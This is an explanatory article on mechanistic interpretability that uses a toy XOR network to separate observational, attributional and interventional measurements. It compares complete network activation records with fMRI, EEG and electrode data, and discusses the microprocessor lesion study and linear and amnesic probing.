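# Attribution and recorded activations: what measurements inside a neural network show about its computation

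## Activations, attribution and intervention: the basic terms

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions. People design the layout of the calculation, but a training procedure sets the numbers it multiplies by, adjusting them gradually until the outputs come close to the desired ones. The finished program may work very well but still be hard to understand, because it contains millions or billions of unlabeled numbers. Interpretability research tries to explain how such a program arrives at its outputs, and *mechanistic* interpretability looks for the explanation in the intermediate steps of the calculation.

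Those steps are unusually easy to observe. A network runs on a computer, so each intermediate number is in memory at some point and a researcher can copy it. An *activation* is one of these numbers, the value that one unit computes on a particular input. Researchers examine activations to find out what information is present at some point in the network. They also divide the credit for an output among the units (*attribution*), and they overwrite activations to see what happens to the output (*intervention*). Researchers use these methods to answer different questions, and it is easy to mistake one answer for another. A network with a handful of units is enough to show the differences.

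### A forward pass through a small network

The network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. It computes:

- s = x1 + x2
- h1 = ReLU(s)
- h2 = ReLU(s − 1)
- h3 = x1
- y = h1 − 2·h2 + 0·h3

The function ReLU (short for rectified linear unit) returns a positive number unchanged and returns 0 for anything else. Like h1 and h2, most units in most networks take a weighted sum of some earlier numbers, add a constant (the *bias*, which is 0 for h1 and −1 for h2), and apply a nonlinear function to the result. The multipliers in the sum are the *weights*, which are 1, −2 and 0 in the last line. Activations change with the input, while weights stay fixed.

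A *forward pass* is one run of the calculation from input to output. This network has only four possible forward passes, so its complete record fits in a small table.

| x1 | x2 | s | h1 | h2 | h3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, a function called exclusive or (XOR). No single weighted sum of x1 and x2 can produce it, so the units in between are necessary. Units h1 and h2 come from a textbook example by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, which Cinar and Gaussier (2017) reproduce in their lecture slides. Unit h3 is an addition, a copy of x1 with an output weight of zero.

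The *gradient* of y with respect to some number in the network is the rate at which y changes when that number changes by a tiny amount and everything downstream of it adjusts. For h1, h2 and h3 the gradients are the output weights, 1, −2 and 0. The gradient with respect to s depends on the value of s. Between 0 and 1, only h1 changes with s, so the gradient is 1. Between 1 and 2, h1 and h2 both change with s, so the gradient is 1 − 2 = −1. At exactly s = 1, where two of the four inputs land, the slope is 1 on one side and −1 on the other, and software uses one of them by convention. A gradient therefore describes the effect of very small changes to an activation and may mislead about larger ones. Gradients are quick to compute because a single *backward pass*, which works from the output back towards the input, gives the gradient with respect to every activation. Training uses gradients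 with respect to the weights, while attribution methods mostly use gradients with respect to activations or inputs.

### Three questions about a unit

The hidden unit h3 carries complete information about x1, since the two are equal in every row of the table. Neither h1 nor h2 does, because they take the same values, 1 and 0, in the two middle rows, although x1 differs. But h3 has an output weight of zero, so it has no effect on the output. A *probe*, meaning a small model trained to predict a property from recorded activations, would score 100% at predicting x1 from h3. That score would not show that the network uses h3 to keep track of x1. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical standards in the field, lists this mistaken inference as a separate failure mode, in which the quantity measured is not the quantity that the claim is about.

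A unit's contribution to the output depends on the rule used to calculate it. A natural rule multiplies each unit's activation by its output weight. On the input (1, 1), the contributions are then 2 from h1, −2 from h2 and 0 from h3, which add up to the output, 0. On (1, 0), they are 1, 0 and 0. This rule implicitly uses zero as the baseline for each activation, but another baseline is just as easy to defend. Suppose we instead compare each activation with the unit's average over the four inputs, which is 1 for h1 and 0.25 for h2. On (1, 0), h1 then contributes 0 because its activation is average, and h2 contributes +0.5 because its activation is below average and its output weight is negative. These contributions add up to the difference between the output and its own average of 0.5. The two rules use the same activations and weights but credit different units on (1, 0). Both give h3 a contribution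 of 0 because its output weight is 0.

An intervention shows what would change if a unit's value were different. On (1, 0), the activation of h2 is 0, and its contribution under the zero baseline is also 0. Yet setting h2 to 1 changes the output y from 1 to −1. A unit can therefore contribute nothing on an input and still have a large potential effect on that same input. Setting h3 to 100, however, leaves y unchanged.

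Unlike changing h3, changing the input x1 from 1 to 0 on (1, 0) changes the output from 1 to 0, because x1 also feeds s. The property therefore affects the output, and h3 represents it perfectly, but h3 itself has no effect on the output.

### Observational and interventional quantities

An *observational* quantity is anything a researcher can compute from undisturbed forward passes. The researcher draws inputs from a stated distribution, runs the network, records activations and outputs, and calculates a statistic, such as a correlation or the accuracy of a probe. The distribution is part of the definition. The correlation between h3 and y is 0 if all four inputs are equally common, +1 if x2 is always 0 in the data, and −1 if x2 is always 1. The weights are the same in all three cases, and h3 has no effect on y in any of them.

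An *interventional* quantity concerns what the network would compute if someone forced one or more activations to chosen values. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) defines an intervention as replacing the chosen variable's equation with a constant and leaving every other equation unchanged. The network then recomputes the units downstream, while those upstream keep their values. Setting h2 to 0 is usually written do(h2 = 0). In the XOR network, this intervention changes only the last row, where y becomes 2, and raises the average output over the four inputs from 0.5 to 1. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives another example, a tiny network in which any positive output stands for "true". On the input (0, 1), its first hidden unit has an activation of −0.34 and its output is −1.2, which stands for "false".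 Forcing that hidden unit to 1.34 raises the output to 0.48, which changes the answer to "true".

The forced value can be zero, an average, or the unit's value on another input. *Look Before You Leap* (2023) uses values from another input, one variable at a time. The choice of value affects what an experiment can show, much as the choice of baseline does in attribution.

Why observation alone falls short is easiest to see with a rival network. Let it have the same hidden units, but let its output be y = h3. As long as x2 stays at 0, the rival and the original produce identical activations and identical outputs, so no statistic on those records can tell them apart, however many passes a researcher stores. One intervention can. Setting h3 to 0 on the input (1, 0) leaves the original's output at 1 and takes the rival's to 0. (Recording inputs with x2 = 1 would also separate them. In a large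 network, though, nobody can be sure of having included the inputs that matter.)

### The network as a causal model

In most sciences, an experimenter who asks what would happen if something changed has to infer which quantities influence which, but a neural network's designers have already specified this. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) explains how a network corresponds to a *structural causal model*, the standard formal model in causal inference. Such a model has outside variables, whose values come from a probability distribution, and inside variables, each computed from its direct causes by a deterministic function. In a network, the inputs are the outside variables, the activations and the output are the inside variables, and the causal graph is the same as the computation graph.

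The model of the XOR network consists of the five equations above and the frequency of each input. Arrows run from x1 and x2 to s, from s to h1 and h2, from x1 to h3, and from the three hidden units to y, although the arrow from h3 has a weight of zero. Because the input distribution is part of the model, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the network and its input distribution together as the object of study. A finding about a network on arithmetic prompts may therefore not hold for the same network on factual questions.

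McGrath and colleagues remark that the difficulties of causal analysis in a neural network are almost the reverse of the usual ones. Researchers know the causal model exactly, down to each parameter, can read all the variables at once, and can intervene as often as time allows. The paper's authors caution that this model describes the network's calculation, and that describing a network this way does not imply it has learned anything about causes in the world.

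### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are *transformers*, and the same vocabulary applies to them with more names. The model first cuts its input text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector of numbers for each. That vector is the starting state of the *residual stream* at the token's position. Each layer then adds two further vectors to the stream:

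stream after layer l = stream after layer l − 1 + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between positions. A layer has several *attention heads* working in parallel. For each position, a head computes a set of attention weights over that position and the earlier ones, uses them to average vectors derived from the stream at those positions, and converts the average into a vector that it adds to the stream. Attention weights change with every input, so they are activations despite their name. The *MLP*, or multi-layer perceptron, works on one position at a time. It expands the stream's vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each, and maps the list back to the stream's width. The entries of the long list are the MLP *neurons*, the closest counterparts of h1 and h2. In the SwiGLU variant, described in *Which the Eye Fears* (2026), two input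 matrices determine each neuron's value, instead of the one in the older design. An MLP usually comes after the attention heads of its layer, so the stream can also be recorded between the two. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives this intermediate state its own symbol.

After the last layer, the model rescales the stream's vector and multiplies it by the *unembedding matrix*. This gives each token in the vocabulary a score, called a *logit*. A final function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Many experiments track a *logit difference*, which is one candidate token's logit minus another's.

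All of this happens at every position, so the record contains one full set of values per token. A hypothetical model with 32 layers of 16,384 neurons each would produce about 52 million neuron activations on a 100-token prompt, not counting the values for the attention heads and the residual stream. But the causal graph has a regular shape, in which arrows between positions pass only through attention and run only from earlier tokens to later ones.

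Each component adds its output to the stream, so the small network's rule of "activation times output weight" also applies here. McGrath and colleagues show that the logits are a sum of terms, one for each layer output, provided the rescaling factor stays at its value from the original run. The sum includes each component's direct contribution to the final score, but not the effect it had by changing the inputs of later layers. Finding out how those layers would have responded to a different value requires rerunning them.

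### A known graph and an open description

People who ask how a network works usually want an explanation that is shorter than a list of equations and uses terms they can follow. The graph does not determine what those terms should be or how large a part of the network each should describe. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) calls this choice of size *granularity*, which ranges from single neurons to whole layers. The parts that engineers have named are not always good units for an explanation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons and single attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations may spread over more than one layer.

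Even when the parts of a network are agreed, more than one description of what they compute can fit. For example, two descriptions of the XOR network fit all four rows of the table. In the arithmetical description, h1 is the sum of the inputs, h2 is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the output is h1 minus twice h2. In the logical description, a positive h1 means "at least one input is 1", a positive h2 means "both are", and the output is "at least one and not both".

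Whether the logical or the arithmetical description is right depends partly on how finely one reads the output. On (1, 1), an intervention can change h1 from 2 to 1. "At least one" is still true, so the logical description still predicts an output of 0. The arithmetical description predicts 1 − 2 = −1, which is what the network returns. If the exact output matters, this result favors the arithmetical description. But if the people who use the network only ask whether y is above 0.5, −1 and 0 are the same answer, and the logical description survives this test and every other in which h1 or h2 takes a value from a different row.

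Trained networks allow far more competing explanations than a network built by hand. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR and searched it exhaustively. They found 85 different subnetworks that compute XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of 535.8 consistent ways to assign logic gates to the neurons of each. Most of the resulting explanations contradict one another, even though every weight and activation was available. Méloux and colleagues grant that toy networks differ drastically from large language models and that the problem might not carry over, but they argue that anyone who expects it to disappear with size has to show why.

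## How a complete activation record differs from brain imaging

Neuroscientists also try to explain how many connected units produce behavior, but they usually lack anything close to a complete record of those units' activity. *Upscaling X-ray nanoimaging to macroscopic specimens* (2021) puts the number of neurons in the human central nervous system at about 86 billion. No instrument records all of them, and the available methods either average over many neurons or record a few.

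### Functional MRI

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) maps activity across a whole living brain without surgery, but it does so indirectly, by measuring changes in blood oxygen. Active neurons need oxygen to produce energy, and they get most of it from nearby capillaries. Their activity also releases substances such as nitric oxide, which widen the small vessels around them. *Uses, misuses, new uses and fundamental limitations of magnetic resonance imaging* (2016) explains that the wider vessels normally deliver more oxygen than the neurons take up, so the blood's oxygen level rises in the active area.

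*Detection and Mitigation of Neurovascular Uncoupling in Brain Gliomas* (2023) describes the last link, which is magnetic. A magnetic field strongly attracts blood that has lost its oxygen, which lowers the scanner's signal. It very weakly repels oxygen-rich blood, so the signal is higher where neurons are active. Researchers call this the blood-oxygen-level-dependent signal, or *BOLD signal*. The scanner divides the head into small blocks called *voxels* and returns one BOLD value for each, typically every second or two.

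Functional MRI tracks neural activity through changes in blood, which responds slowly. *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery* reports that the signal dips very slightly for a second or two after a stimulus, peaks at about four to five seconds and then takes roughly ten seconds to recover. The peak is about three seconds wide, according to *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity* (2022). Neurons fire within milliseconds, so a sequence of events in one region merges into a single peak.

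The number of neurons that share one value depends on the size of the voxel, and published figures disagree. *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades* (2025) gives 16,000 to 24,000 neurons for a voxel of 1 to 1.5 cubic millimeters. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* (2019) gives an average of 40,000 neurons per cubic millimeter of human cortex, or about a million in a 3 mm cube, a common voxel size. But *Gene transcription profiles associated with inter-modular hubs and connection distance* (2016) gives 1 to 2 million "neurons and other cells" for one cubic millimeter. The other cells don't explain the gap, since the ultrasound paper counts only two of them per neuron. A million neurons is reasonable for the 3 mm voxel but looks too high for the 1 mm one.

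Smaller voxels are possible, but each gives a weaker signal relative to the noise. *Flexible encoding of multiple task dimensions in human cerebral cortex* used a scanner with a very strong 7-tesla magnet, but still used 3 mm voxels and took one image of the brain every two seconds, to get a stronger signal rather than a sharper picture. *Unlocking near-whole-brain, layer-specific functional connectivity with 3D VAPER fMRI* reached 0.8 mm, but each image took about 12 seconds. A newer scanner, described in *Next-generation MRI scanner designed for ultra-high-resolution human brain imaging at 7 Tesla* (2023), covers the whole brain with 0.56 mm voxels, but even these hold about 7,000 neurons each, at 40,000 neurons per cubic millimeter. Noise in so many voxels can also produce false detections, as a well-known scan of a dead salmon showed.

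Better scanners will not remove every ambiguity. In *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, Logothetis (2012) argues that fMRI's main limits come from how the brain is organized. The BOLD signal follows a region's input and internal processing more closely than its output. In recordings from monkeys, the blood response sometimes continued at full strength when neurons had stopped firing. Excitation and inhibition may also look alike in the signal, because inhibiting a neuron takes energy too. In one region of the cat's brainstem, metabolism rises while firing falls. But several studies of human visual and motor cortex found that inhibition lowered the signal. A researcher who sees a change in BOLD therefore can't be sure whether firing rose or fell.

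For example, suppose a scanner treated the three hidden units of the XOR network from the previous section as one voxel and returned only their sum, h1 + h2 + h3. For the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the reading would be 0, 1, 2 and 4, while the outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 0. The reading is highest on (1, 1), where the output is 0, because activity in h2 adds to the reading but subtracts from the output through its weight of −2.

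### EEG, MEG and electrodes

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that the same electrical activity produces outside the head. Both follow events within milliseconds. But each sensor picks up a mixture of signals from many places. Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Causal Discovery from Indirect Neuroimaging Observations*, write the EEG mixture as

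sensor values ≈ L × source activity + noise

where L is a matrix stating how strongly each source reaches each sensor. Working backwards from the sensors to the sources is difficult even when L is known exactly. Take three sources, a, b and c, and two sensors that read a + b and b + c. If a and c are both 1 and b is 0, both sensors read 1. If b is 1 and the others are 0, both sensors again read 1. No amount of extra recording with these two sensors will separate the two cases. Researchers get a single answer by adding assumptions, for example that few sources are active at once, and the answer is then only as good as the assumption.

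Electrodes inside the brain record far more local signals, but they cover less of the brain. Logothetis distinguishes the spikes of individual neurons right beside the electrode's tip, the combined spiking of small groups within 100 to 300 micrometers, and slower voltage changes from populations within 0.5 to 3 mm. In people, doctors usually implant electrodes for medical reasons, such as locating the source of epileptic seizures, so the patient's treatment largely determines which neurons a researcher can record.

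### Recovering causes from indirect signals

Neuroscientists who want to know which regions influence which others often have to infer it from signals like these. A common test is *Granger causality*, which checks whether the past of signal X improves a prediction of signal Y beyond what Y's own past provides. But if region A drives region B and the vessels in A respond two seconds later than those in B, the BOLD signal rises first in B, and the test may give the wrong direction of influence. *Dynamic causal modeling* (DCM) is meant to avoid this by fitting equations for the neural activity and the blood response together, but the calculation becomes too slow for large numbers of regions.

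The program in *CausalMamba* (Bae and Cha, 2025) first estimates each brain region's blood response and the neural activity underneath it, then uses that estimated activity to predict the strength and delay of each connection. Bae and Cha trained it entirely on simulated brains. In simulations of six regions, it correctly classified 65% of the possible connections as excitatory, inhibitory or absent, compared with 47% for both dynamic causal modeling (DCM) and Granger causality.

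There is no complete record of the true connections in a real brain to check results against, so Bae and Cha instead tested whether their program could find a well-known chain of three visual areas, V1 to V2 to V4, in scans of 1,081 people. It found the full chain in 88% of them, while the older methods found it in fewer than 1%. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a program that reported the same chain for everybody would score 100%. Bae and Cha did consider the related risk that their program might memorize the identity of each region, and ran versions with shuffled region labels. The test also doesn't measure how often the program is wrong about connections that aren't already established.

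Bae, Park and colleagues spell out what such methods have to assume. Neural activity must be recoverable from the scan, and no unmeasured part of the brain may influence several measured regions at once. Their method also relies on changes over time in how regions affect one another. Those changes stand in for the interventions that researchers cannot make in a healthy person's brain. Under these assumptions, they prove a bound on the error that can be put roughly as

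error in the graph ≤ error with the true activity + K × error in the recovered activity

where K limits how much the estimated graph can change when the activity estimate changes. In their EEG simulations, traditional methods scored only about 0.16 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards finding real connections and penalizes false ones. Across their simulations, the new method scored two to three times as high as the methods they compared it with. When they applied it to real fMRI scans, they checked only whether its connections looked anatomically sensible, and they say plainly that this does not validate the causal graph.

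For an artificial network, the last term of the bound is zero and researchers already have the graph, but they still have to find out what it computes.

### Counting the activations of GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, so its neurons produce 36,864 values per token. A 100-token prompt gives 3,686,400 values, or about 15 megabytes at four bytes per value. The model's 144 attention heads add 727,200 attention weights on the same prompt, and the residual stream adds more values.

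*fMRI Beyond the Clinic* (2004) reports about 150,000 voxels in a typical whole-brain scan, roughly four times the number of MLP neurons in GPT-2 small. But each voxel's value combines the effects of a great many neurons over several seconds, while each value in GPT-2's record belongs to one neuron at one token.

| | Artificial network | Scans from outside the head | Electrodes in the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
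| Coverage | Every unit | Whole brain with fMRI; mixed signals from many sources with EEG and MEG | Tissue near the electrode |
| Resolution | One value per unit per token | Thousands to about a million neurons per fMRI voxel; milliseconds in time for EEG and MEG | From one neuron to a population within about 3 mm |
| Noise | None from sensors; tiny rounding differences between machines | Large enough to limit voxel size in fMRI | Present, and recordings can change over time |
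| Repeatability | The same input gives the same values | The brain changes between repetitions | Neurons change, and the electrodes eventually come out |
| Wiring | All connections and weights known | Not measured by these signals | Not measured by these signals |
| Intervention | Any activation or weight | None from the scan itself | Possible at selected sites, mostly in animals |

### Olah's case that networks should be easier to understand

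Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, lists these advantages in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). He writes that he knows little about neuroscience but is struck by how much easier his own job is. He argues that researchers should use all of these advantages if they want to understand neural networks quickly, since neuroscientists have spent decades on the brain and are only starting to understand it.

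With a complete record of a network's activations, a researcher can collect every neuron's response to millions of images and return to the same neurons if the first recording missed something. The network's weights also show whether each connection excites or inhibits and how strongly, which brain researchers may not know even after they obtain a wiring diagram. Olah claims that someone willing to do the work can sometimes read an algorithm directly off the weights.

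Olah also points out that many networks reuse their weights. An image network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so a neuron that detects a curve in one corner has copies everywhere else. He estimates that the early visual layers of InceptionV1, a widely studied image network, have only about 1,000 distinct neurons, few enough for researchers to look at each one, while the first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million. Language models reuse weights across tokens, so GPT-2 small has the same 36,864 MLP neurons whether the prompt contains ten tokens or a thousand.

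Researchers can also generate images to distinguish what an artificial neuron detects from what is only correlated with it. A neuron that responds to photographs of dogs might detect the whole head, an ear, the fur or something in the background that often appears with dogs. In *feature visualization*, a researcher starts with random noise and adjusts the image step by step to increase the neuron's activation. Olah reasons that if an entire dog's head appears, the neuron must be responding to the head, because only things that raised its activation would have entered the image. He adds that researchers usually restrict the process to keep the pictures recognizable, and that these restrictions affect what appears.

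Many people can study exactly the same artificial neural network. Olah and his colleagues all know that neuron 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 is a car detector, and other researchers can check this or build on it. Neuroscientists can't share a neuron this way, because each animal has its own neurons, and even the researcher who recorded one soon loses access to it.

Olah compared language models with brains in a 2026 keynote at Cosyne, a large computational neuroscience conference. According to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), an attendee's account, he argued that language models are easier to study than brains, so if researchers can't understand the models, they probably can't understand the brain either. The attendee accepted this but thought it didn't address what the audience cared about, because many of the neuroscientists who have stayed in the field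 want to understand animals. Success with language models also would not show that the same methods work when most of the neurons can't be recorded.

### What a complete record leaves out

A complete record covers every activation on the inputs a researcher chose to run. Four rows cover every possible input to the XOR network. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens. Researchers can only sample from these, and a neuron may behave differently on prompts they never tried. Still, they can sample far more than a neuroscientist can. For *BrainExplore*, Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues (2025) used one of the larger collections of fMRI responses to pictures, which has about 10,000 images for each of its eight subjects. They used a model to predict each brain's responses to 120,000 more images.

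In the same study, Wasserman and colleagues broke the activity of about 40,000 voxels per person into recurring patterns. One of their tools was a sparse autoencoder, a method from network interpretability that rewrites each response as a sum of a few learned patterns. To interpret each pattern, they collected the images that produced it most strongly and had AI models suggest descriptions. They turned these into a list of about 1,300 concepts and scored each pattern by how consistently its images matched a concept on the list. With measured scans alone, the sparse autoencoder found a reasonable match for 104 of the concepts on average. Adding the predicted scans raised this to 219. Because the patterns were learned from brain data but interpreted using the list, a pattern that matches nothing on the list will look uninterpretable. The same problem arises with a complete record of a network's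 activations, because activations don't come with labels.

Anyone can download GPT-2 or InceptionV1 and record all of its activations, but companies that sell access to their most capable models usually return only text. Only the companies' own staff can make a complete record of those models, so the advantage of many researchers being able to study the same network mostly applies to models with public weights.

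### A complete record of a network that reads the brain

Brain-to-speech decoders are neural networks that turn recordings of brain activity into sound, so studying them can combine a sampled record of the brain with a complete record of the network. Maghsoudi, Mishra and Dutta (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Reveals Shared Causal Subspaces in Brain-to-Speech Decoders*, studied a decoder that uses signals from electrodes deep in the brain. One participant spoke, silently mouthed and imagined each of 100 Mandarin sentences, twice in each way. Silent speech is harder to decode, and the researchers wanted to know which parts of the decoder could use information from spoken sentences.

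The decoder has an early stage with 64 units, which picks up short patterns in the signal, and a later stage with 512 units, which combines information over longer stretches. The researchers took a decoder trained on, for example, mouthed speech and ran it on a mouthed sentence. They then ran it on the same sentence spoken aloud and copied some of the resulting activations into the first run, an intervention called *activation patching*. If the decoded sound moved closer to the correct sound, the copied activations had supplied useful information.

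Copying a single unit changed the correlation between decoded and correct sound by an average on the order of only 0.0001. Copying small groups of the most effective units improved the decoding of mouthed and imagined speech, but adding more units eventually made it worse. Copying from spoken sentences helped most, while copying from the silent conditions did not improve the decoding of speech aloud.

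In the early stage, different source conditions mostly had different best units, but in the later stage their best units overlapped about five to eight times as much as chance would predict.

These findings rest on direct interventions on the decoder, and their implications for the brain are less certain. Maghsoudi and colleagues suggest that mouthed speech shares structure with both other kinds, and that spoken sentences may help most because participants hear their own voices. This is plausible, but the decoder received only what the electrodes picked up, and training shaped how it used that signal, so two conditions could share units in the decoder without sharing neurons in the brain. The researchers also note that they had only one participant and one type of decoder.

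### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

It is hard to test whether a complete record of a brain or a trained network would be enough to understand it, because nobody has the correct explanation to compare with the result. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a system that does have a known explanation, the MOS 6502. This 1970s processor was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Engineers understand it at every level. It fetches an instruction, decodes it, and moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. It adds numbers using adder circuits, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

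An earlier project had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed the connections among its 3,510 transistors. The resulting simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording wrote that most neural datasets at the time covered hundreds of cells over tens of minutes. They used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviors and simulated ten seconds of each. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so the data show them starting up.

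The first analysis used an algorithm that groups units by their connections. It sorted transistors from one area of the chip into several types, some of which matched real roles, such as holding a value between clock ticks. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the grouping did not explain how the processor works.

Jonas and Kording next damaged the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, and checked whether each game could still draw its first picture. All three games could in 1,565 cases, and none could in 1,560. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two of the games and 186 for just one. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) The transistors perform simple operations such as adding, which aren't specific to any game, so Jonas and Kording point out that a neuroscientist would be quite wrong to call some of the last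 group "Donkey Kong transistors".

These lesions are interventions, so they establish causation: Donkey Kong does fail without a certain transistor. But they show very little about what the transistor does. Similarly, fixing h2 at 0 in the XOR network gives a wrong answer only on (1, 1). Someone could call h2 "the (1, 1) unit" on that basis without learning that it cancels what h1 has counted.

Jonas and Kording also looked for *tuning*, the tendency of a unit to be more active for certain values of a stimulus. They compared how often each transistor switched on with the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, with curves much like those published for neurons. They know from the chip's design that none of the five they show is directly related to the pixel's brightness. The tuning probably arose because stages of a game differ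 both in brightness and in how they use the processor.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" imitates a brain scan by averaging the switching of transistors over patches of a chip. The averages had region-specific rhythms and looked surprisingly like real brain signals, but the rhythms were side effects of the computation. The paper then applies a Granger causality test to these averages and checks the results, which researchers working on human scans cannot do. The test correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, the register that collects results. But when the chip ran Donkey Kong, the test also found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and when it ran Pitfall, the test missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

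Last, Jonas and Kording analyzed the activity of all 3,510 transistors together and reduced it to six underlying patterns. Some patterns closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These signals are real and important, but the researchers recognized them by comparing the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. Finding the clock also did not explain how the processor handles information.

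### How far the chip result carries over

Neurons are noisy and analog, work in parallel and typically have thousands of times more inputs than a transistor. The brain also evolved, whereas a small team of engineers designed the 6502 processor. Jonas and Kording list most of these differences and agree that they call for caution, but they argue that many of them should have made the chip easier to analyze. The chip is small and deterministic, and they could measure or change any part of it. They see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a harder system.

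A stronger criticism is that the experiments were crude. Starting a video game mixes many of the processor's operations together, so a lesion that stops the game doesn't reveal which operation failed, and a lesion to a part that start-up never uses has no visible effect. Jonas and Kording also accept this criticism, writing that lesions would have meant much more if they could have controlled exactly which instructions the chip ran, and that they could have searched for an adder had they known that processors contain them. The study therefore shows that these particular methods gave misleading answers when applied to a complete record with a broad behavior and no good hypothesis about the parts, not that a complete record is useless. Researchers who study neural networks can run more controlled experiments, because they can give a network two prompts that differ in one word and see what changes.

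Methods that examine one unit at a time have a better chance of working on a trained network than on the 6502 chip. The chip runs whatever program is in memory, and all three games share its adders and registers, so no transistor could have been specialized for Donkey Kong. Training stores much of what a network can do in its weights, and one ability may depend on particular units, as it seems to with Olah's car detector. The difference is smaller for language models because their behavior depends heavily on the prompt, and a unit that matters for a question about Paris may perform a general function, such as copying a word from earlier in the text.

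## What can be decoded from activations, and whether the network uses it

One way to find out what information a network's activations contain is to *decode* a property, which means predicting it from the activations alone. The property might be the sentiment of a review, a word's part of speech or the location of a city. Successful decoding is good evidence that the activations contain the information, but it doesn't establish that the network uses it, as unit h3 in the XOR network illustrates. People often conclude that a network uses information just because they can decode it.

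### Linear probes

The most common decoder is a *linear probe*, which computes a weighted sum of activations:

score = w1·a1 + w2·a2 + ... + wn·an + c

Here a1 to an are the recorded activations, while the weights w1 to wn and the constant c belong to the probe, not the network. For a yes-or-no property, a score above 0 counts as yes. To train a probe for sentiment, a researcher runs the network on, for example, 1,000 film reviews that people have labeled as positive or negative, and records the activations of one layer. An optimizer adjusts the probe's weights, but not the network's, to make the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The researcher tests the probe on new reviews, because a probe with hundreds of weights can fit chance patterns in its training data. In *ten-fold cross-validation*, the researcher divides the reviews into ten parts and, for each part, tests a probe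 trained on the other nine.

Keeping the probe linear limits how much it can compute itself. A linear probe can predict the XOR answer from h1 and h2 by checking whether h1 − 2·h2 is above 0.5, but no linear probe can predict it from x1 and x2. The hidden layer has therefore made the answer easier to decode. A more flexible probe, such as a second small neural network, could compute XOR from x1 and x2, so it would score 100% on both the inputs and the hidden layer.

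### From a high score to a claim about use

Written out in full, the inference from decoding to use has four steps:

1. A probe predicts property P from a layer's activations on new inputs.
2. The activations therefore contain P, and the probe reads it rather than working it out.
3. The layer contains P because later units need it.
4. The network therefore uses P to produce its output.

A probe may detect something that is only correlated with P in the data. If x2 is 0 in every recorded input, h1 always equals x1, and a probe on h1 predicts x1 perfectly. But on all four inputs, a linear probe on h1 can reach at most 75% accuracy. New test inputs don't reveal the problem if they come from the same narrow set.

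The probe may also have memorized the answers. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this with *control tasks*, in which each word is given a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. Nothing in the network's training would lead it to represent these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorized which word goes with which label. They called the gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task *selectivity*. If a probe scored 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, for example, the 97% would be weak evidence that the network represents parts of speech.

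Control tasks don't test whether later units depend on the property. A probe that reads x1 from h3 has a single weight, so it can memorize almost nothing, yet h3 has no effect on the output.

Elazar and colleagues tested use more directly in 2021 with *amnesic probing*. They trained a probe for a property and removed from each activation vector the part that the probe reads:

new vector = a − ((w·a) / (w·w)) × w

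They then trained another probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and continued until no linear probe did better than guessing. Finally, they ran the rest of the network to see whether its predictions got worse. In BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the removal hurt the model's predictions, and removing some easily decoded properties had little effect.

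Removing these directions is an intervention, so it gives evidence about whether the network uses P that probe accuracy does not. But each removed direction may also carry other information, and removing many directions damages a network whatever they encode. Elazar and colleagues therefore compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. This accounts for the general damage, but the rest could still come from losing a property that usually occurs with P.

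### What a decoder's weights mean

It is tempting to look at which units a probe weights most heavily and conclude that they carry the property. Haufe and colleagues explained in 2014, in work on brain imaging, why this can go wrong. Suppose two units have the values

- a = signal + noise
- b = noise

The best decoder is a − b, which recovers the signal exactly. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, then a is 4, b is 3 and the difference is 1. The decoder gives a and b weights of equal size, although b carries no signal and only cancels the noise in a.

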